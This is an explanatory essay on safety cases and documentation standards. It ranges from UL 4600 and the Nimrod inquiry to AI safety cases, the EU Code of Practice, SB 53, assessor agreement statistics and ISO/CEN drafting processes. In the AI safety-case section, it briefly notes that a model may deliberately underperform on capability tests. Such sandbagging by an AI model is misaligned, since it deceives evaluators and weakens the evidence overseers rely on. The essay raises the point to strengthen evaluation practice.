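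Much of the 281-page document consists of prompts that remind engineers of things they might forget, from lightning strikes to pieces of black tyre on fresh black asphalt. The prompts belong to numbered requirements and are graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A company can depart from a highly recommended prompt if it records its reasons, and can ignore a recommended one. Koopman says companies need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle. An assessor can therefore look for a response to a prompt or a reason for departing from it, but still has to judge whether the reason is sound.

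Some requirements are more specific. For example, a company has to keep a hazard log, though UL accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard also requires a company that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well to report at least how often the sensors miss real objects and how often they detect objects that are not there. The committee could agree on what to measure without agreeing on how low these rates should be.

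UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a company may meet all of them and still have an inadequate safety case. Its scope also states that design teams are expected to add items to the lists of prompts.

Conformity involves a self-audit and an independent assessment. The independent assessor can be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. There is no special certificate, and a company does not have to announce the result. Koopman says "the only people that know about it are the people in the room," so people outside the company have very little to check.

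UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that continue after the product enters service. Fratrik and Nneji explain that these indicators show whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the field look as expected. The shuttle company could record how far away its sensors first detect each pedestrian, and investigate if more than 1 in 1,000 detections are at under 15 metres. Exceeding that rate would mean that the safety argument no longer held, even if no one had been hurt.

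An indicator can itself miss problems. The shuttle's sensors cannot log a pedestrian they never detected, so the company would need another source, such as staff who review video. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that companies can find many example indicators but often no explicit reason why a given indicator contributes to safety. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor whether the first ones work.

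### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report of the official inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire were between 17 and 37 years old.

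BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, at a cost of £400,000 according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the failings of the safety case. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fatal one, and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

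On paper, the project had a hazard list, a structured report and an independent adviser. If a standard had also required the company to state the number of open hazards on the first page, and the adviser to list the reports it had read, someone with no knowledge of fuel systems could have spotted the problem and stopped the sign-off. Judging whether the fire risk was tolerable was harder and required someone who knew the aircraft.

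Haddon-Cave listed a dozen failings of military safety cases in general and repeated them in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). They included excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Auditors tended to look at the process rather than the substance, and safety case writers set out to argue that a product was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar evidence, including from a former railway inspector who said auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

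Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write the documents themselves, keep them short and give front-line staff a major part. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, stressed that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled author.

Britain set up a military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. Its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on lessons from the Nimrod, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the same failings in its advice to nuclear inspectors. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" and rejected it. In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", provided that people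 use them properly.

### Safety cases for advanced AI models

Since 2024, AI developers and public bodies have taken up the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have drafted templates for them, including one for arguing that a model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks.

Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, think this work departs too far from the practice it borrows from. They object mainly to the timing. In most of the AI proposals, the developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests revealed no dangerous abilities. They reply that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and testing is only one step. They want an AI safety case to begin before training and to cover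 decisions such as changing the training to limit what a model can do with chemical or biological weapons.

They also criticise a template that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. That argument matters because a model can fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

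The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can usually predict what a thicker turbine blade will do, whereas AI developers often cannot predict how a change in the training data will affect a model. Developers can at least record what they changed and why, and an assessor can check that record.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the whole approach, arguing that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development. The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt's worry, since the people who wrote it began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. It is a weaker argument against safety cases in general, because people who had already reached that conclusion might have ignored raw evidence too.

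Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first frameworks for AI safety cases, suggested turning successful arguments into fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues reject this, arguing that a safety case should change with the product and its context. However, a fixed rule would give assessors something definite to check. A committee could reasonably set fixed rules for the parts that stay the same from one model to the next, such as which records a developer keeps, and leave the rest open.

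### The framework and the model report in the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a similar design and applies to models with systemic risk. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and xAI signed this chapter only. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

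A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risk across its models. For each of four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a simulated company network without help. The company sets the tiers itself and explains why they keep the risk acceptable.

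For each model, the signatory then sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time of release. This report is separate from the Code's Model Documentation Form and much closer to a safety case. In it, the signatory justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

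The chapter lists security measures, such as multi-factor authentication. A company can replace many of them, but has to explain in the report how the alternative achieves the same objective. UL 4600 similarly requires a written reason for departing from its highly recommended prompts.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company chooses the evaluators and includes their available reports in its own report, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators keep control over publication.

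Much of the text relies on the words "appropriate" and "state of the art". The chapter defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best at a given time, so a company's duties depend partly on what its competitors do. This keeps the requirements current, but an assessor cannot look up what counts as best practice.

### California's SB 53

California wrote this design into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, use outside assessors and take account of national and international standards.

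When these developers release a new model, they also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to follow their own frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is easy to prove that a developer skipped a named test it promised to run before every release, but much harder to enforce a promise of "appropriate testing", so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the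 new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### What an outsider can check

In the EU, the AI Office can check more than the public can. It receives frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws. The public gets summaries, which leave out sensitive commercial information and are published only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the public gets the framework itself, with some redactions, but only a summary of the risk assessments.

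Even with full access, some parts are much easier to assess than others:

| Part of the EU documents | An assessor can establish | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Whether each tier has a measure | Whether the tiers are in the right place |
| Test results | Whether the report gives the scores, the methods and sample outputs | Whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability |
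| External evaluation | Who tested the model and with what access | Whether the evaluators were adequately qualified |
| Justification | Whether it includes a safety margin and conditions for failure | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Updates | Dates, version numbers and lists of changes | Whether an event undermined the justification enough to require an update |

The sample outputs are a good example of a requirement that is easy to check but weak. A model report has to include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Suppose a software fault spoiled 10% of the test runs and made the model look less capable than it was. The chance that at least one of five samples would show the fault is

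1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 30 samples the chance rises to about 96%. The AI Office can request more, and it would often need to.

A standard that asks for an argument lets companies use different methods under the same rules and adopt better ones without waiting for a committee to revise the text. But the outcome depends more on the assessor's judgement. ISO 26262 also leaves room for judgement, but two engineers who disagree about how well drivers could control a car usually end up one grade apart, while assessors who disagree about a safety case may disagree about whether the company can release the product.

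There is also not enough evidence to show whether the benefits of requiring safety cases outweigh the drawbacks. *Safety Cases* sets out the research needed, starting with what the people who rely on safety cases need from them and how safety cases could meet those needs. In the EU, the AI Office assesses every provider of general-purpose models that relies on the Code, which should make verdicts more consistent than if private assessors made them. But if the AI Office accepts a bad argument from one provider, the others can copy it.

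## Wording a documentation requirement so that assessors agree

A committee that wants assessors to reach consistent verdicts on a developer's documents has to settle most possible disagreements in the wording of its requirements. Because requirements must be objectively verifiable, the ISO/IEC Directives prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength". They also forbid committees from specifying a product's reliability or lifetime when no known test can verify the claim reasonably quickly, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace such a test.

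A clause that breaks the rule might read, "The developer shall describe the training data in sufficient detail and take appropriate steps to remove personal information." Suppose the developer writes one page about its sources and runs a filter that deletes phone numbers and email addresses. One assessor, thinking of business customers, finds a page sufficient, while another, thinking of newspapers that want to know whether the developer copied their articles, expects a list of websites. They could also disagree about the filter, since it leaves people's names in place. Neither can prove the other wrong from the text, because it does not specify the reader or purpose for which the detail must be sufficient, or the standard for judging whether the steps are appropriate.

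Laws often contain vague words and leave authorities and courts to interpret them. For example, the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) uses 242 metrics to assess the quality of such summaries.

Assessors may reach different verdicts on even a precise requirement if each invents a way to check it. ISO/IEC guidance on drafting documents for conformity assessment, revised in February 2026, separates requirements for the thing being assessed from methods of checking it and from rules for running the assessment scheme. It also lists comparability of results among its principles.

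### Clear to the developer and clear to the assessor

Software standards have often broken the verifiability rule. In *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, Fenton and Page (1993) treated each standard as a set of requirements and found that they could not objectively assess conformity to most of them. In *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards*, Pfleeger, Fenton and Page (1994) counted more than 250 software standards and suspected that many had codified practices whose effectiveness nobody had rigorously demonstrated. Both papers came from a British research project that ran from 1990 to 1995 and applied its methods to three major industrial projects, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *SMARTIE* page.

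The 1994 paper also reports a case study of almost two million lines of code. It concludes that small, simple changes to how committees write standards can significantly improve the information a company has about its systems, especially when the standards concern data collection. This is encouraging for model documentation, which is largely collected data.

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) examined a draft of what became IEC 61508 to see whether a developer could tell what each requirement involved and whether an assessor could tell if it had been met. A requirement can be clear to one and not to the other. For example, the draft required a verification report at the end of every development phase. An assessor could easily check that a report existed, but the developer had little guidance on what an acceptable report contained.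 Another requirement, that source code be "readable, understandable, and testable", was unclear to both.

Fenton and Neil gave their top grade for objectivity to all 28 requirements in the British safety standard for pushchairs, and their lowest grades to many in the IEC draft. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone knows what a pushchair is for. Fenton and Neil make a similar point when they note that nobody would write a single product standard for cars, ships and bicycles.

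To show how a committee could repair a vague requirement, they rewrote "readable" in four ways:

| New requirement | What the assessor checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A report justifies the code's readability | The report exists | Whether the report is convincing |
| The report also explains how each variable is named after a real-world entity | The explanations are there | Whether they help a reader |
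| The ratio of commented to uncommented code is at least 1 to 4, and no module exceeds 1,000 lines | A software tool's count | Whether the comments are any good |
| An independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years' experience of technical editing spends at least three hours on the module and rates it 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4 | The reviewer's qualifications, hours and rating | Whether another reviewer would agree |

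An assessor can check all four objectively, although readability itself remains subjective. The last relies on an expert's opinion, but the committee has specified whose opinion counts and how much work must go into it.

### Dividing a requirement into determinations

Computer security has a well-developed method for turning requirements into questions for an assessor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes it as SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), a companion to its catalogue of security and privacy controls. The document divides each control into determination statements, and the assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

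One control limits failed attempts to log in. An assessor determines separately whether:

- the organisation has defined how many consecutive failed attempts it allows;
- the organisation has defined the period in which it counts them;
- the system enforces the limit;
- the system automatically responds as the organisation has specified, for example by locking the account.

For each control, SP 800-53A lists possible evidence under three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing the people responsible, and testing whether the system behaves as expected. Here, the assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator how the lock works, and then type a wrong password six times. If the policy allows five attempts and the account is still open, the system fails the third statement, even if its documentation is good.

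Assessors also need to do comparable amounts of work, so NIST defines levels of depth and coverage for each method. Basic coverage, for instance, means a representative sample. In the draft that introduced the current format, NIST (2021) says that organisations can use the procedures for both self-assessment and independent assessment, so both kinds of assessor can answer the same questions.

The method lets an organisation choose the number of attempts itself, so one that allowed 500 could still satisfy all four statements. A documentation standard would have the same weakness if it let developers decide how much data they may leave undescribed.

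### Measuring whether assessors agree

A committee can wrongly believe that its wording is testable. The best evidence comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which organisations use to judge whether people with disabilities can use a website. The drafters set a numerical target for testability, and researchers later measured whether the guidelines met it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first version of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 1999. One checkpoint was "Use clear and simple language", but people did not know how to comply with it, according to *Testability Costs Too Much* in A List Apart. Critics complained that developers were ignoring such vague guidelines. W3C's *Understanding Conformance* (2007) states that every success criterion in version 2.0 is testable by a combination of automated checks and human evaluation. A criterion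 that relied on human evaluation counted as testable if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion.

That target is lower than it sounds. If 80% of evaluators would pass a page and 20% would fail it, two evaluators picked at random have a 68% chance of agreeing (0.8² + 0.2²).

Evaluators often fail to reach 80% agreement on whether a web page meets the success criteria in WCAG 2.0, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2010) reports on 22 experts and 27 non-experts who evaluated four fairly complex web pages. About half of the success criteria fell short of 80% agreement. Experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. For non-experts, the figures were 49% and 42%. *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2012)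 found that agreement among 25 experienced evaluators averaged 70 to 75% and almost never reached 80%. *On the testability of WCAG 2.0 for beginners* found that students on an accessibility course could reliably test only eight of 25 basic criteria.

Four pages are a small sample, and a web page is harder to judge than a form with fixed fields. But W3C had drafted these criteria to be testable, so a committee should probably measure how often assessors agree before it publishes a standard. It could give a dozen assessors the same five sets of documents, then rewrite any clauses they disagree on.

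The percentage of agreement can mislead, because assessors sometimes agree by chance. Two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the documents. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each assessor says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

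Suppose two assessors check 200 fields in a developer's documentation. Each marks 140 fields as met, and they agree on 170:

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: met** | 125 | 15 |
| **First assessor: not met** | 15 | 45 |

The observed agreement is 170/200, or 0.85. Each assessor says "met" 70% of the time, so by chance they would both say "met" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "not met" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

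κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary.

Now suppose that each assessor rejects only ten of the 200 fields, but they reject different ones. They agree on 180 fields, or 90%, which looks better, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. The assessors don't agree on a single faulty field, although the audit was meant to find the faulty fields. Committees should therefore publish the full table as well as the percentage.

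Kappa measures consistency and not accuracy. Two assessors who misunderstand a clause in the same way will get an excellent score.

### Rewriting "describe the training data"

The clause "The developer shall describe the training data" gives an assessor almost nothing to check. The sentence "We used text from the internet" would arguably satisfy it. A committee could tighten the clause step by step, but each step would have some drawback.

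A documentation requirement has to start by naming the model version and the stage of training it covers, and by asking for a list of datasets with their sources and dates. An assessor then knows what should be on the list. A clause that covers only pre-training leaves out the example answers and human ratings used in later training, so those need their own clause. The requirement also has to define "dataset", or a developer could describe everything it collected as one dataset called "web data".

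A shared unit makes the entries comparable. For text, the developer could state how many tokens from each dataset the model processed, counting repeats. If the requirement didn't say whether to count repeats, two honest developers could report very different numbers for the same training run. But tokens don't suit images or sound, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Token counts also give a large, low-quality dataset more prominence than a small, influential one.

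Developers may combine thousands of datasets, so the committee needs a threshold, such as 1% of all tokens processed, to keep the list short. For a model that processed 12 trillion tokens, 1% is 120 billion. English Wikipedia, with about five billion words, would fall far below that unless the developer repeated it many times. Developers could split a dataset to get under the threshold, so the clause should make them combine datasets from the same source before applying the threshold. Most collections of medical records would also fall far below it, so sensitive kinds of data may need a separate rule with no threshold.

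The committee can also require the developer to keep, as evidence, the logs from which it calculated each figure and to show them to the assessor, who can then recalculate the figures. But this costs money and helps only people with access to the logs, so a customer who reads the published document still has to trust the figures.

Some sources are confidential, so the clause needs a **permitted omission**. The developer may withhold a source's name if a contract requires secrecy, but must mark the field "withheld", give the reason and still state the number of tokens. Readers can then tell a withheld name from one the developer forgot to enter. However, developers may sign confidentiality agreements more readily if doing so excuses them from disclosure.

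Last comes the rule for the **verdict**. The finished clause might read:

- For each dataset that supplied at least 1% of the tokens processed in pre-training, the developer shall state the name, source, dates of collection and number of tokens.
- The developer shall combine datasets from the same source before applying the threshold.
- The developer shall state the combined tokens from all smaller datasets, and the total.
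- The developer shall keep the logs behind each figure and show them to the assessor on request.
- The developer may withhold a name or source that a contract requires it to keep confidential. It shall mark the field "withheld" and give the reason.
- The developer meets this requirement if every field is complete or validly withheld, the figures add up to the stated total within 1%, and each figure is within 1% of the logs.

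Suppose an imaginary developer submits this:

| Dataset | Source | Collected | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Public web crawl | 2019–2025 | 8.4 trillion |
| Computer code | Public repositories | 2024–2025 | 2.1 trillion |
| Books | Withheld: licence agreement | 2024 | 0.9 trillion |
| Smaller datasets | | | 0.3 trillion |
| Stated total | | | 12.0 trillion |

The rows add up to 11.7 trillion, which is 2.5% short, so the developer does not meet the requirement. Any two assessors will agree on that without knowing why the total is short. The developer may have forgotten a dataset or miscounted.

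A strict rule would fail a table that is missing 0.3 trillion tokens just as it would fail a blank page, so a standard might allow time for corrections. The developer then passes if it accounts for the missing tokens, but the table still doesn't show whether the web pages were accurate, whose languages they left out or whether the books were worth including.

### Model documentation with and without fixed questions

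When model cards are voluntary and nobody fixes their fields, developers often omit information or publish no card at all. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the study found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, and that the cards' structure and contents mostly departed from established guidelines. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, note that developers often leave the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact blank.

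Hugging Face has grown greatly since Liang's study. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that in December 2025 it had 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881, or about a third, had no documentation file. Liang's count and this one use different definitions, so they do not show whether documentation practice has improved. Many of these models are also experiments by individuals, from whom nobody would expect a full report.

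The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on a fixed set of indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, led from Stanford University, published the first edition in October 2023. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 32 on the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its distribution and use. The wording is often close to that of a good standard. For example, a developer earns the point for training data size only if it states the size in suitable units to at least one significant figure.

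Two researchers independently scored ten companies using public information, and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores before discussing their disagreements. After the companies had a chance to contest their scores, the average was 37 out of 100. If each researcher awarded points at about that rate, chance agreement would be about 53% and kappa about 0.68. This is reasonable agreement for a first attempt, but both researchers belonged to the team that wrote the indicators, so outsiders might have agreed less.

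| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Used company reports where available and public sources otherwise |

The editions differ too much for the averages alone to show a rise and fall in openness, though the Index's researchers describe the 2025 result as a deterioration. The 2024 edition kept the indicators but let companies supply information directly and covered a different group of companies. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, including some on data acquisition and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A better comparison would follow the same companies on the indicators that did not change.

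The most useful result for standards comes from the 2024 edition, in which developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They gave answers to specific questions that they had not given in response to years of general appeals for transparency, although the prospect of a public ranking probably helped too. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 also shows that the questions were answerable, though xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

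### Do countable items drive out informative ones?

Critics of testable wording worry that committees will require whatever they can count and drop what readers need most. This happened to some extent with the web guidelines. A List Apart complained that W3C's testability rule was excluding criteria integral to disabled people's use of the web. Clear language matters a great deal to someone with a cognitive disability, but evaluators disagree about what is clear. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, shared the concern but thought abandoning testability altogether would be "a grave mistake". It suggested that W3C reconsider both the 80% level and the rule that every criterion must be testable.

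To compare model cards with a draft American template, Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted a card as compliant if at least one of its headings partly matched a heading in the template. They call this the lowest bar for compliance, and a developer could meet it with one partly matching heading and no text beneath it. They also found 14 documentation files, totaling 56.5 gigabytes, that contained model parameters and no documentation. A rule that required only that a documentation file exist would have accepted all 14.

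Yang and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of sufficiency, based partly on how often each of 217 items appears in the documentation of 240 popular projects. This rewards developers for reporting what others already report. If hardly anyone describes a model's risks, describing them counts for less, even though the rarity of such descriptions is part of the problem. A single person did the coding and rechecked only a small sample at least two weeks later. That recheck shows whether the person was consistent but not whether anyone else would agree.

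A standard can cover subjective qualities as well as countable items, so the objection holds only for standards that consist entirely of countable items. *Software Product Evaluations*, an appendix to the American military software standard MIL-STD-498, includes criteria such as "understandable" and "presents a sound approach". It describes some criteria as subjective and does not require the developer to prove that a document meets them. The developer must instead evaluate the document against the criteria and identify possible problems for discussion and resolution. W3C's draft of WCAG 3.0 (2026) takes a related approach by supplementing requirements with assertions, which are documented statements about the procedures an organisation follows.

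A standard could require someone outside the development team to review the section on a model's known limitations against a fixed set of questions and record every problem. The developer would then have to answer each one in writing. An assessor could check the reviewer's independence, the record and the answers without judging whether the section is good. Requiring a minimum number of limitations would be a mistake, since developers would pad the list with trivial ones.

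A careless reviewer could still approve a poor section, so requiring two reviewers who work separately would be sensible. In the 2012 web study, Brajnik and colleagues found that pooling the results of two experienced evaluators worked best. Together, the two caught at most 76% of the true problems, and 24% of the problems they reported were false.

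## How standards bodies act before experts agree

Even a well-worded requirement needs a committee's approval. In ISO and IEC, the members of a committee are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, rather than companies or individual experts. Each national body usually forms a "mirror" committee, where companies, researchers, public agencies and consumer groups agree on a national position. The national body also nominates experts to the working group that drafts the text. Those experts give their own views during drafting, but only the national bodies vote.

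### From a first draft to a vote

The working group revises its draft until it thinks the whole committee could accept it. National bodies then send comments, in which they normally identify a clause, explain what is wrong with it and propose new wording. After the working group has dealt with these, the draft goes to enquiry, a twelve-week period in which every national member of ISO or IEC can vote and comment.

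The ISO/IEC Directives set two conditions for a draft to pass the enquiry vote. At least two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate in the committee must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Suppose 24 participating countries vote, 18 for and 6 against. The draft meets the first condition, with 75% in favour. But if two countries from outside the committee also vote against it, 8 of the 26 votes are negative, or 31%, and the draft fails. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted. Countries then vote on a final draft, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

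The committee's leaders also have to judge whether there is consensus. They must hear objectors and try to resolve serious objections, but no single country or company has a veto. A national body that thinks the committee has treated it unfairly can appeal to ISO's or IEC's management.

CEN and CENELEC use a similar process of public enquiry, a Formal Vote that gives larger countries more weight, and ratification. Their members must then adopt the European standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

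Committees can reach consensus without settling a technical dispute. If delegations disagree about whether a test is valid, they can change "shall" to "should", move the test to an annex that is only informative, or let each developer choose and justify a method. These compromises make a standard easier to approve, but they usually make it harder to check whether developers comply.

### Documents with an expiry date

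ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement than a full standard. In exchange, most of them have a short life:

| Document | Use | Approval | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only, such as a survey of methods | Simple majority of participating members that vote | No fixed date |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | An urgent need, often ahead of a full standard | Simple majority of participating members that vote | Within 3 years; 6 years at most |
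| Technical specification | A subject still under development, or one on which a full standard cannot yet win support | Two-thirds of participating members that vote | Within 3 years; 6 years is the recommended limit |
| International workshop agreement | A quick agreement made outside the committees | Consensus of the workshop's participants | Within 3 years; 6 years at most |
| International standard | Settled rules | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Within 5 years |

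Suppose experts agree that AI developers should report how much of a test appeared in the training data, because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. But suppose they disagree about how to find the overlap. Some search only for identical passages, while others also want to catch paraphrases. A technical report could describe both methods. A technical specification could require each developer to report the overlap and name its method. After a few years of published figures, the committee might know enough to choose one method for a full standard.

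Unlike a technical report, a technical specification or a PAS can contain requirements worded with "shall", so an assessor can check conformity with it as strictly as with a full standard.

### Hazards without a fault

The car industry used a publicly available specification (PAS) for a problem that ISO 26262 does not cover. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driver-assistance system can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. For example, a camera might mistake a life-size photograph on the back of a van for a pedestrian and make the car brake hard on a motorway. Engineers call freedom from this kind of risk "safety of the intended functionality".

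ISO published ISO/PAS 21448 on this subject in January 2019. ISO wrote it for emergency systems, such as automatic braking, and for assistance systems that a driver supervises at all times. It said that engineers could also consider it for higher levels of automation but might need additional measures. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022. It was more than three times as long and covered every level of driving automation, including cars that drive themselves.

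The method sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers first describe what the function should do and its limits, then look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual road marking. They change the design or restrict the function's use until the known hazardous scenarios pose an acceptable risk. Then they search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, for instance through long road trials and varied simulations, and keep watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

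Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses a criterion for acceptable risk, justifies it and derives a testing target from it. If a manufacturer decides that false emergency braking must happen less than once in 100,000 km, it needs about 300,000 km of representative driving without one false braking event to support that claim with 95% confidence. An assessor can check the distance and the records, but has to judge whether once in 100,000 km is good enough. After more than three years of experience with the publicly available specification that preceded the standard, the committee agreed on a wider scope and a fuller procedure, but still left the choice of criterion to manufacturers.

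ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a current provisional document that adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. It sets out a lifecycle for datasets, from specifying what the data must cover to verifying and maintaining them. Engineers can specify that the data must include pedestrians at night because they know what the network is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what it will be used for. Under the rules for a PAS, ISO/PAS 8800 is due for review by December 2027 and must be converted to another type of document or withdrawn by December 2030.

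### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union needed full standards for the AI Act, because a provisional document cannot become a harmonised standard and give a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the European Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.

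In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. A new request in the second quarter of 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

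JTC 21's secretariat attributed the delay to the standards being complex and the first of their kind, the time needed to reach consensus, and many of the experts being new to drafting standards. It did so in a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people registered for that meeting, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. But few people know both AI engineering and how to write a requirement, so the two explanations are compatible.

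ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, already covered management systems for AI, but the Commission found that its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from those of the AI Act. The JTC 21 committee therefore had to write its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

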